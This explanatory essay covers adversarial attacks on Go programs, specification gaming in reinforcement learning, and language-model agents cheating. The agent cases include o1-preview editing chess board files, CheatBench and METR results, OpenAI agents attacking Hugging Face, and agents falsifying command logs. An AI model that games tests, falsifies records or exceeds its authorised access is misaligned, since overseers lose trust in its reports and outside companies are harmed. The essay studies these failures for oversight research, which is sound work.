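KataGo's developer described the weakness more precisely in a discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo solves many other problems about whether a group can survive, including ones with similar liberties inside the group, but it consistently fails when there is a large ring. Breaking the ring removes the error in many of these positions, even if the small group inside remains surrounded. He had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for evaluating a group's safety that fails on large rings.

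The vision transformer's defeats are evidence against the idea that convolutional layers are the whole cause. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the developer pointed out that the attacks on the transformer and on the nine-round defender still used rings. Tseng and colleagues agree that most of the attacks that worked reliably belong to the same family. People find the variants much alike and about equally easy to defend against, but the networks do not seem to apply what they learn from one variant to the next.

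Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the common cause. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spots, so none of them exploit its errors. Kong and colleagues could observe this directly in Connect Four, because a solver gave them the true value of every position. In 117 of 814 lost positions, the losing side went on to win because the other copy failed to take advantage. When that happens in training, the value network learns from the result that a lost position was good.

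A single persistent weakness is much easier to supervise than many unrelated ones, because a supervisor who knows about rings can watch for large ones and call in a person when one forms. The gift attack is a reason not to rely on that alone, since nobody knew of it until an attacker found it. Defending against a known attack took fairly little computing in these experiments, but over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that finding attacks with less computing might eventually make a robust Go program possible.

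### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has kept improving in ordinary play. Its first official release to support transformer networks came out on 29 July 2026. Its developers describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier ones, and began using them for self-play in late August. According to KataGo's training site in September, the new networks are probably still weaker than they should be because of problems in training. The site's update log does not mention cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues tested networks from no later than May 2024, so the win rates they report may be too high or too low for the current ones.

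Shin's match against KataGo in July 2026 gives some idea of the gap between a top player and the program when the player uses no adversarial tricks. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that he said beforehand it was impossible for a person to beat such a program in an even game. He won the series with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18.5 points, but The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he still could not say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently with two stones. Shin therefore needed a head start in ordinary play, whereas Pelrine could give an earlier version nine stones and still win by using the cyclic attack.

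In the first game of the match, Shin's estimated chance of winning briefly rose above 99% before he made a serious error and lost. The estimate was probably sound, but it depended on strong play afterwards. In the cyclic games, KataGo's estimate of over 99% was wrong about the position itself. Someone who sees only a graph of the estimates cannot tell these cases apart.

Shin also said that KataGo "doesn't take desperate risks" when it is behind. A weaker player who is losing will often try a dubious move that a particular opponent might answer badly. The cyclic attacker's whole strategy relies on such moves.

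The attack has practical limits. Training the cyclic attacker took the equivalent of six years on one V100 chip, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker had to query the same unchanging network a huge number of times. A defender that kept learning, or an operator who noticed the odd games and cut off access, would make that training harder. But once the strategy exists, a person can learn it from game records and try it on a program that nobody has queried.

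Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng and colleagues see Go as a favourable case for defenders, because the programs are so strong and an attacker can do so little on each turn. The experiments tested only Go, so they cannot settle this disagreement. They do show that a program can be much better than people on average and still make blunders that people would avoid. KataGo is still superhuman in ordinary play, but people who know the right trick have beaten it repeatedly.

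### When to believe the stronger player

A calculation with invented numbers shows when the rule about stronger players works. Suppose that 90% of blunders and 5% of good moves look bad to an observer. If a move looks bad to that observer, the odds that it is a blunder are multiplied by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18.

If one move in 1,000 is a blunder, and 90% of blunders and 5% of good moves look bad to an observer, then in 100,000 moves, 90 blunders and 4,995 good moves will look bad. The probability that a bad-looking move is a blunder is therefore 90 / 5,085, or about 2%, so an observer who defers to the program on these moves will be right about 98% of the time.

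Now suppose an opponent raises the blunder rate to one move in 20. The same 100,000 moves now include 5,000 blunders, of which 4,500 look bad. Of the 95,000 good moves, 4,750 also look bad. The probability that a bad-looking move is a blunder is now 4,500 / 9,250, or about 49%. The program and the observer are as good as before, but deferring to the program when a move looks bad is now right only about 51% of the time.

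A blunder rate of one in 20 is high, but an attack could produce it. If KataGo makes 125 moves in a game and passes up six chances to save its ring, about one move in 20 is a blunder. If only one of the 125 moves is a blunder, a bad-looking move has about a 13% chance of being that blunder, so the program would usually be right about any one disputed move, even in a game it lost to the attack.

The observer's judgement may be worse than assumed above, since even the grandmasters in the teaching test often missed AlphaZero's move. If half of all good moves looked bad, then even with one move in 20 being a blunder, a bad-looking move would have only about a 9% chance of being one.

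A specific objection can be much stronger evidence than a general impression. An observer can check on the board that the opponent can capture a 40-stone ring on the next move and that the program's move does nothing to prevent it. Suppose such an objection still catches 90% of these blunders but wrongly condemns only one good move in 10,000. Even if just one move in 1,000 is such a blunder, the observer will be right about 90% of the time. A beginner can then have good grounds for overruling KataGo. The commentators had no such check on AlphaGo's odd replies after Lee's move 78.

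A second strong program is a useful check only if it does not share the first one's weakness. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are separate programs, but all three learned by self-play and have lost to cyclic attacks. If one of them evaluates a ring of stones as safe, agreement from the others adds little evidence that it is. A program trained to attack, or a person who knows the pattern, would be a better check, even though either might lose an ordinary game to all three.

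KataGo rates AlphaGo's move 37 favourably, and its known weaknesses give little reason to doubt that rating. The position had only 37 stones and no large ring, and neither player was trying to exploit KataGo.

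## Do the rules and the score of a game keep such strategies harmless?

The main objection to treating game programs as a warning about oversight is based on how little harm they can do. When KataGo misjudges a ring of stones, it only loses a game of Go. AlphaZero takes in a position and outputs a legal move. In Go, it can only place a stone on one of the board's 361 intersections or pass, so however strange its strategy, the worst outcome is a lost game. Anyone can know this without predicting its moves. Winning is also exactly what the designers want the program to do, so a stronger program serves them better even if they have no idea how it wins.

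Writers who worry about surprising strategies concede much of this objection. Yudkowsky granted that Go's rules are fully known and called the game "much less rich than the real world". The article in The Conversation suggests asking whether one would put a "sociopathic genius" in charge of any job being considered for an AI system. It answers "Maybe" for chess and Go, but expresses much stronger doubts about looking after a grandmother or controlling a Predator drone. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, thinks the choice of what AlphaGo should maximise matters little within Go, but expects the same choice to matter a great deal in real life, where nothing limits the setting. So the objection is strong for Go, and the dispute is about how far it extends to other tasks.

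### The four parts of a game

Researchers who train programs by reward describe a game by its states, actions, transitions and reward. The states are the situations that can arise. In Go, a state is the arrangement of stones, whose turn it is, and enough of the game's history to apply the rule against repeating positions. The actions are what a player may do in each state. The transitions determine which state follows each action. For example, placing a stone adds it to the board and removes any stones it captures. The reward in Go is the result of the game.

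A strategy picks an action in every state. Suppose H(s) measures the harm done in state s. Then, for every possible strategy:

harm in any state reached ≤ the largest H(s) among all states the actions can lead to

The right-hand side does not depend on the strategy, so the limit holds even for strategies that nobody can predict or understand. In Go, every state is an arrangement of stones on a board, so the limit is practically zero, and the objection is right to that extent.

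Even with the limit, the program can do its job well only if the reward matches what the designers value. In Go it does, because the designers prefer a win to a loss and a win earns a higher reward. With only these two outcomes, a program that increases its expected reward must also win more often.

Many tasks outside board games meet neither condition. Before using a program in the real world, engineers often train it in a simulator that only approximates how the world behaves. They also often reward the program for a score that usually correlates with their goal, because the goal itself is hard to measure or is reached too rarely for the program to learn from.

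Either gap allows specification gaming, which means scoring well by the stated measure in a way its designers did not intend. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from AI research. They separate programs that exploit the reward from programs that exploit weaknesses in the environment, but acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. The distinction matters because the usual fix for the first kind is a new reward, while the usual fix for the second is a repair to the environment.

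### When the score differs from the aim

OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and these points were the program's reward. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, the researchers had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

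The trained program steered the boat into a lagoon and circled there, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average. Suppose a full course takes 100 seconds and has 50 targets worth one point each. A boat that circles and hits three targets every five seconds would score 60 points in that time and could keep scoring.

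DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to show how rewards for intermediate steps can change which strategy is best. Circling earned points because the targets kept coming back. A potential-based reward does not change the best strategy, because it depends only on how much better the new state is than the old one. If the boat gained a point for every metre it moved closer to the finish and lost a point for every metre it moved away, a full circle would earn nothing.

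The rules limited the damage in CoastRunners, as the objection predicts, because the boat existed only in the game. The score was also exact, but it measured something other than the race, so further training could only have made the program better at circling.

A similar mismatch appeared in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which a separate program controls each unit of an army. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units and their shields, but one of the game's species has shields that recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the programs learned to spare enemies of this species, wait for their shields to recover and damage them again.

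Researchers have met the same problem since the early days of simulated evolution, in which a computer repeatedly copies the best candidates with small random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 such stories, chosen from 90 submissions. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims wanted to evolve virtual creatures, made of blocks, that could walk. He rewarded their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel further. Sims then changed the simulation so that each creature lost the energy of its starting position before he measured its speed.

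Having a person judge success does not reliably ensure that a program does what was intended. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched pairs of video clips of a robotic claw and chose the one that came closer to grasping an object. Because its reward depended on the judges' impression, the program learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, which looked as good as a real grasp from that angle. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that helped the judges see depth.

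### When the simulation differs from what people think it is

A computer game follows its code, including any mistakes in it. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to maximise the score in Q*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. In each round they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, had each copy play, and combined the 50 best into the next version.

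One of the resulting strategies was to wait until an enemy was close and then jump off the edge, so that the enemy followed and died. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the network lost a life this way but earned enough points for a new one, and it repeated the cycle indefinitely. Lehman and colleagues instead say that a bug kept the game from counting the lost life. In the other strategy, the network completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The game failed to move on to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to almost a million, compared with a previous record of about 24,000 for such programs.

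The researchers found both strategies by looking at how their networks played. The game's original developers had not known about the second bug, although they had worked on a different version. The bug was easy to miss because the network that exploited it still scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games. Someone who watched three new games would have had about a 39% chance, (22/30)³, of never seeing it exploited. The average score, 263,242, would have shown only that the network had improved greatly.

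In hide-and-seek, the weak point was the simulated physics. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams in a virtual playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. They rewarded one team for staying hidden and the other for finding it, and gave no reward for handling objects. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes up to six strategies that emerged in turn as each team adapted to the other. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were using objects as shelters, and after another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb into them.

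The researchers had hoped for strategies like these, but others depended on flaws in the playground. In an early version without boundaries, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever, so they always won. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let them push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

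Here the reward matched the aim quite well, since the surfing seekers found the hiders, but the guarantee about transitions failed. If only the playground matters, surfing is a clever way to win, but a robot trained there would stand on a real box without moving.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber measured this kind of failure more directly in an experiment with the shooting game Doom. They trained a neural network to imitate the game and then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. Dharna and colleagues quote the pair's account of an early player that moved so that the monsters never fired, or so that fireballs vanished as they formed. It scored very well in the imitation, but Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a strategy will fail in the actual game, usually because it leads to situations that the imitation gets wrong.

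Fixing a flawed reward does not rule out flaws of this second type. In other runs of the StarCraft battles, the researchers gave no bonuses for damage. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought the programs were learning to fight. When they looked at the battles, they found that the units had left the area where the trained programs controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player had then taken over and fought competently.

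### A shot that pilots may not practise

In 2020, the US military research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs fought each other and then a human pilot in simulated fighter aircraft. One program beat the human 5–0. Simpson, citing the military analyst Paul Scharre, reports that it strongly tended to shoot while the two aircraft were flying straight at each other. Human pilots instead try to get behind their opponent. The head-on shot is so dangerous that the rules forbid it in training. It is also extremely hard, because a pilot has only a split second to fire and spends it avoiding a collision.

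A score can favour such a shot, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that attacking head-on wins 90% of fights, loses 5% and ends in a collision in the other 5%, while attacking from behind wins 70% and loses 30%. If a win scores +1 and a loss or a collision scores −1, the head-on attack has an expected score of 0.80 and the attack from behind 0.40. If a collision scores −20 instead, the expected score of the head-on attack falls to −0.15 (0.90 − 0.05 − 1.00). The two attacks have the same expected score when a collision scores −9. A program that maximises the first score will therefore choose the head-on attack even if its designers consider a collision ten times as bad as a defeat.

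Whether the program did anything wrong is less clear here than in CoastRunners. Air forces forbid the shot in training because no exercise is worth a pilot's life. A commander with an uncrewed aircraft in a real war might accept the risk and see the tactic as a discovery. The shot might also fail outside the simulator, since, as Simpson notes, success in simulation may not predict success in the air. Nobody can tell from the 5–0 score whether the strategy was brilliant or reckless, because that depends on the value of things the score left out.

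### How people noticed

None of these strategies hurt anyone, which supports the objection. They wasted some computing time, and the researchers noticed them, fixed the reward or the simulator, and trained again. This is a good reason to use simulators. But both collections include only cases that someone noticed and chose to report, so they cannot show how often such strategies go unnoticed.

In many of the cases, the first clue was a result that seemed too good. In 1997 Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design the control software for a system that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. He rewarded braking that put little stress on the aircraft and the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspicious. The evolved software was applying a force too large for the computer to store. The simulator sometimes recorded that force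 as zero, so a design that would have been disastrous on a real carrier got the best score.

Results that seem too good are sometimes genuine. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a multiplexer, a circuit that passes on one of several input signals. The system's solutions seemed to have too few rules to work, and the experimenters expected to find a bug. They checked every possible input, and every answer was correct. The system had saved rules by using the order in which the software applied them. The experimenters could check every case because a multiplexer has few inputs. One with 11 on/off inputs has 2¹¹, or 2,048, cases. Go has far too many possible games for anyone to check a strategy this way.

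Strategies can also exploit the tests used to check them. Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the organism's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it had become faster. The speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. He found that the test always used the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared.

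He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds across generations in the normal environment. The organisms had no understanding of the test, but deleting those that failed it was enough to favour those that behaved differently during it.

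A more capable program can also find flaws that weaker ones missed. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained a program to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. It succeeded 40% of the time, while earlier methods had often failed. When the researchers studied the recorded games, they found that the program had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, which made every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance at random. When one beside the player happened to look like the Oracle, the game's software recorded a success. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspect that earlier programs missed this trick because they explored less effectively.

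This weakens the argument that greater skill makes a program with an exact score more useful. Greater skill helps when the score matches the aim, as it does in Go, but otherwise years of sensible behaviour from weaker programs may be poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave. People could recognise these tricks once they looked, because anyone can see that a boat going in circles is not racing. In a task where experts cannot tell good work from bad, they might mistake a trick for a good but unexpected strategy, like AlphaGo's move 37.

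### Limiting what a program can do

A case from nuclear fusion shows how restricting actions can help even when the reward is incomplete. A tokamak uses magnetic coils to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a network to control the coils and rewarded it for keeping the plasma stable. In one experiment, it succeeded by using coils that the engineers had installed for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the tokamak. Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project, recalled that the physicists were surprised that it worked at all and asked the team not to do it again because they feared something would break.

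The reward included no penalty for mechanical strain. The team could have added one, but they would have had to decide how much strain to accept for how much stability, and the reward might still have omitted something else. Instead they removed those coils from the network's actions and retrained it, and it still controlled the plasma. The retrained network could not strain the machine through those coils, even with a strategy that no one understood.

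The restriction worked because the physicists knew what the coils did to the machine. A 1997 tic-tac-toe tournament at the University of Texas shows what can happen without such knowledge. Students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One program, produced by simulated evolution, won many games by immediately placing a mark extremely far away. Opposing programs expanded their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. Lehman and colleagues call these moves "non-existent", although an infinite board seems to allow them.

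The program had only named a square. The description of the game said that a move put a new mark on the board, but left out that each move also went into another computer program. Chess or Go could have the same problem if a program's moves went into faulty software. The limit on harm is therefore only as reliable as people's knowledge of everything an action affects.

The objection is right that people can limit the harm from a strategy they do not understand by limiting the program's actions, as long as they know what every permitted sequence of actions can lead to. It is right about the score only where the score includes everything that matters, or where the actions are so limited that the score's omissions cannot cause damage. Go meets both conditions, while CoastRunners is harmless only because its actions are limited. An armed aircraft that maximised the score of a simulated dogfight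 would meet neither condition.

The number of available actions is a poor guide to how much harm they can do. AlphaZero has up to 362 options for each move in Go, while a computer keyboard has only about 100 keys. But someone at the keyboard can send money, delete files or persuade a stranger, because the computer stores files and is connected to banks and other people.

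## What happens when a system can act outside the game it was given?

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. It becomes an agent when software called a harness runs the commands it writes and returns the results, so it can read files, start programs and get help from other systems. If someone tells such an agent to win a chess game, its goal is the same as AlphaZero's, but it can do much more than make legal moves.

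The agent plays on a board stored in a computer file, alongside the software that runs the game and sometimes a strong chess program. The agent can use any command the computer will carry out, so the harm it can do depends on what the computer can access, not on the board.

Actions outside the game, which AlphaZero cannot take, make the most difference when an agent would otherwise lose. Suppose an agent plays chess at a rating of 1,500 and its opponent at 3,500. By the Elo formula, the agent's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(2000/400)), or about one point in 100,000 games. If acting outside the game wins once in 100 tries, it is about 1,000 times as effective as playing normally.

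### A match against Stockfish

In early 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, had several language models play chess against Stockfish. The models played Black and could run commands on the computer, according to Fortune (2025). In the prompt, the researchers asked the models to win against a powerful chess engine, gave them a command for submitting moves and suggested that they look around first.

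The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February, according to a TIME report that the blog Schneier on Security quotes. OpenAI's o1-preview, trained to reason at length before answering, tried to cheat in 37% of its trials, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 11%. The copy of TIME's report in the AI Incident Database adds that the study covered seven models, and that the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after the researchers prompted them to. Chess.com's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* notes that other models never worked out how to cheat, and that the release version of o1 did not cheat.

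Few of the attempts worked. According to Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, only o1-preview won by getting around the rules, which it did in 6% of its games. If the 37% attempt rate and the 6% success rate refer to the same games, about one attempt in six succeeded.

Some models got moves from a chess engine, and others altered the game's files. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the recorded position so much in its own favour that its opponent resigned.

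According to Xataka On, Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, considers it "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating for using the moves available. In this case, those moves included rewriting the board. On this view, the researchers should have told the models to make only legal chess moves.

The set-up gives his objection some support. The researchers had invited the models to look around, and no language model had a realistic chance of beating Stockfish by ordinary play. A person given an impossible task may reasonably suspect that there is a trick to it. But the researchers had also told the models how to submit their moves. The sentence o1-preview wrote fits either reading, because it distinguished winning from winning fairly, but nobody had explicitly asked the model to win fairly.

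The study therefore does not show whether the model misread the request or understood it and did something else. In either case, a user who wanted a game of chess would not get one, but clearer instructions would correct the problem only if the model had misread the request.

### CheatBench's chess and Go positions

In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the request clearer and the task possible. Their benchmark measures cheating in ten categories of work, from mathematical research to protein design. The board-game category has 30 hard chess puzzles and 20 full-board Go positions, all favourable to the agent according to repeated engine searches. The prompt describes a tournament between models to evaluate their playing ability. It presents the opponent as another model's agent, but the opponent is really Stockfish or KataGo.

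Each agent has an hour, can restart the position up to six times, and wins if the opponent resigns. Nobody trains the agents during the test, so winning is a goal given in the prompt rather than a reward. If an agent pursues the win by any available means, that tendency presumably comes from its earlier training.

The prompt encourages agents to look through the game's files, where the researchers have left a clue to engine help. Finding the clue does not count as cheating. An agent cheats if it asks any engine, including the opponent's, for help with its moves, or if it alters the game's or the opponent's files. The researchers use a language model to check the record of each game for cheating. Failed attempts count, and so do attempts the agent later admits.

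| Agent | Chess and Go: games with a cheating attempt | Average score over all ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but had one of the highest average scores for cheating, so an agent's behaviour in one kind of task is a poor guide to how it will behave in another. A rate of zero may mean that the agent recognised the shortcut and chose not to use it, or that it never found the shortcut. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

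More capable agents may simply find more opportunities to cheat. On four matched tasks, none of them a board game, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three current models. The older models also cheated less often when they found a clue, so better searching does not fully explain the difference in cheating.

### How much the wording matters

Phan and colleagues also repeated a chess test by Dean Valentine. The original prompt said that the aim was to measure the agent's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". They changed only that sentence, to say that the aim was to measure its "chess ability with other players". GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to 0%.

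Each of these rates comes from only 20 games, but the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Fable cheated in six games, all with the original prompt. If the wording had made no difference, the chance of all six occurring with that prompt would have been about 1%. The result supports Bergstrom's objection, since much of what looks like a disposition to cheat can come from a request that no agent could fulfil by playing chess.

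Explicit reminders had more mixed results. With "Don't cheat!" added to CheatBench's chess prompt, Astra and Fable never cheated, but Muse Spark cheated in 20% of games and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 87%. With a request to solve the problem themselves and submit their own work, the rates were 0% for Astra and Fable, 27% for Muse Spark and 73% for Gemini. Unclear instructions cannot explain Gemini's cheating after these reminders. They may explain much of Astra's cheating without a reminder, although "Don't cheat!" also reduced its average cheating rate across all ten categories from 47% to 3%, and some of those tasks already included explicit prohibitions.

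CheatBench's main board-game test leaves out the prohibition, and there is a case for doing so. Phan and colleagues point out that an interviewer does not list every forbidden action, and that stating a ban tells the agent what someone may be checking. But people routinely expect software agents to use whatever tools they find. A customer who asks an agent to analyse a chess position would probably be pleased if it consulted Stockfish. The test relies largely on the word "tournament" to show that its situation is different, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is enough.

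The rate also depends on the harness. When a general-purpose harness replaced the one from the model's maker, Muse Spark's rate in the board games rose from 50% to 94% and Astra's from 25% to 57.5%, while Kimi K3's fell from 31% to 14%. A supervisor who has tested a model with one set of tools therefore cannot assume it will behave the same way with another.

Across CheatBench, agents cheated more often when they said they suspected a test of their honesty (74.6% of episodes) than when they did not (62.3%). This does not show that suspicion encourages cheating, because an agent that has found a planted clue has both more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat.

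### One test with three results

Cheating can also make it impossible to say how capable a system is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

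In June, METR (2026) published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Under METR's usual rule, which counts attempts to cheat as failures, the estimate is about 11.3 hours. If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours. If they are left out, it is 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

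An invented example shows how one set of results can give such different answers. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person a day. It solves three properly, fails two and breaks the rules in five. Its success rate is 30% if the five count as failures, 80% if they count as successes and 60% (three out of five) if they are left out. The model's 50% horizon is below a day at the first rate and above a day at the other two. Leaving tasks out also removes evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

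METR counts exploiting bugs in the test and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, but it thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

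This makes GPT-5.6 Sol's record a much weaker reason for trust than a chess program's, because someone first has to find out which of Sol's successes were real.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced it after six days at OpenAI.

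The instructions were much clearer here than in the chess studies. They stated that an agent should use only the prescribed weakness and would fail if it used anything else. In the transcripts the investigators checked for this, agents often wrote that their actions were unintended, and none concluded that the attack was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

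The design of the test explains more of the agents' behavior than the instructions do. The test's creators estimate that they had unintentionally made 30–40% of the practice programs impossible to break into through the prescribed weakness. An agent given one of these tasks could pass only by faking a solution, and these agents were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. The impossible tasks help explain why the agents tried to fool the test, but not why hundreds of them were prepared to attack another company in the process.

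The first explanation, as The Decoder summarised OpenAI's account in July, was that the agents had wanted to steal the answers. METR's investigators later examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. In their reasoning, 97 agents showed interest in the scorer, the software that would mark their work, and 89 showed interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. These percentages are rough because another AI model did the sorting and the investigators had no time to check it closely.

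The agents had little need to steal answers, because within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues to how this check worked.

OpenAI had never switched on such a check. As METR understands it, the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags, but hundreds of them spent days trying to get round the nonexistent check. Much of this behaviour came from the agents' mistake about how they would be marked. Someone who assumed that a capable system must have a good reason for a strange action would have looked for a deeper purpose.

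### Surprising actions and incomprehensible ones

People who hear what these agents did can usually understand it at once. Someone who has never played chess can tell that altering the recorded position is not a way of winning at chess. With move 37, by contrast, experts knew what AlphaGo was trying to achieve but could not judge the move. People had not thought of the agents' actions in time, so in Yudkowsky's terms the actions are examples of cognitive uncontainability, but not of the strong kind.

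Each type of cheating reported for the chess and Go agents can be described in one short sentence, as can METR's example from GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hugging Face incident is a partial exception, because the investigators could explain the aim of the main projects but not always why the agents expected them to work. For example, METR could not determine why some agents thought that Hugging Face might host the practice programs they had to break into.

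These records cannot show how common incomprehensible strategies are, because people can count only the strategies they recognise. CheatBench's judge checks for a few types of action that its designers thought of in advance, and METR can mark an attempt as cheating only if it notices the cheating. A trick that no one understood would probably appear in both sets of results as an honest success.

People can miss even a simple trick if they look in the wrong place. If an agent gets a move from Stockfish and plays it, the move is legal and probably excellent. An expert who saw only the board might think the agent had found the move itself. Anyone who read the agent's commands would immediately see where it came from, even without understanding the chess.

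Foresight failed even though researchers had known for decades that systems exploit gaps in their tests, and OpenAI had received a direct warning. In late June, agents gained administrator access to a software store they shared, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, dealt with the weakness and replaced the store's contents, then approved new experiments on 7 July. By the next day, agents were using the new store to exchange messages. Expecting more trouble there didn't require superhuman insight, although few people would have predicted a campaign by 700 agents against an outside company.

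The volume of text made monitoring harder. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript and about 65 working years for all of them. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing. These agents made errors, and one described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. The messages were also full of abbreviations and hard to follow out of context.

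So difficulty in comprehension did play a part, but it came more from the amount and form of the record than from the ideas. A person could understand almost any single step after enough explanation, but no one could have followed all the agents while they worked. Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July, apparently because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

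Other companies have also found such incidents late. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and in July 2026 disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, a fourth case turned up in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It dated from January, so the company had held the evidence for about seven months before anyone noticed it.

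A monitor also needs reliable records. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 OpenAI transcripts, agents had falsified the record of a command or its result. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials meant to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the investigation under the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Whatever its purpose, a false record would also mislead a human reader.

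METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, and that OpenAI detected and reported it, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried if future models showed far less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It does not think an outside test before release can show whether such a drop means that models cheat less or that they hide it better.

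## Should a person follow advice that they cannot judge?

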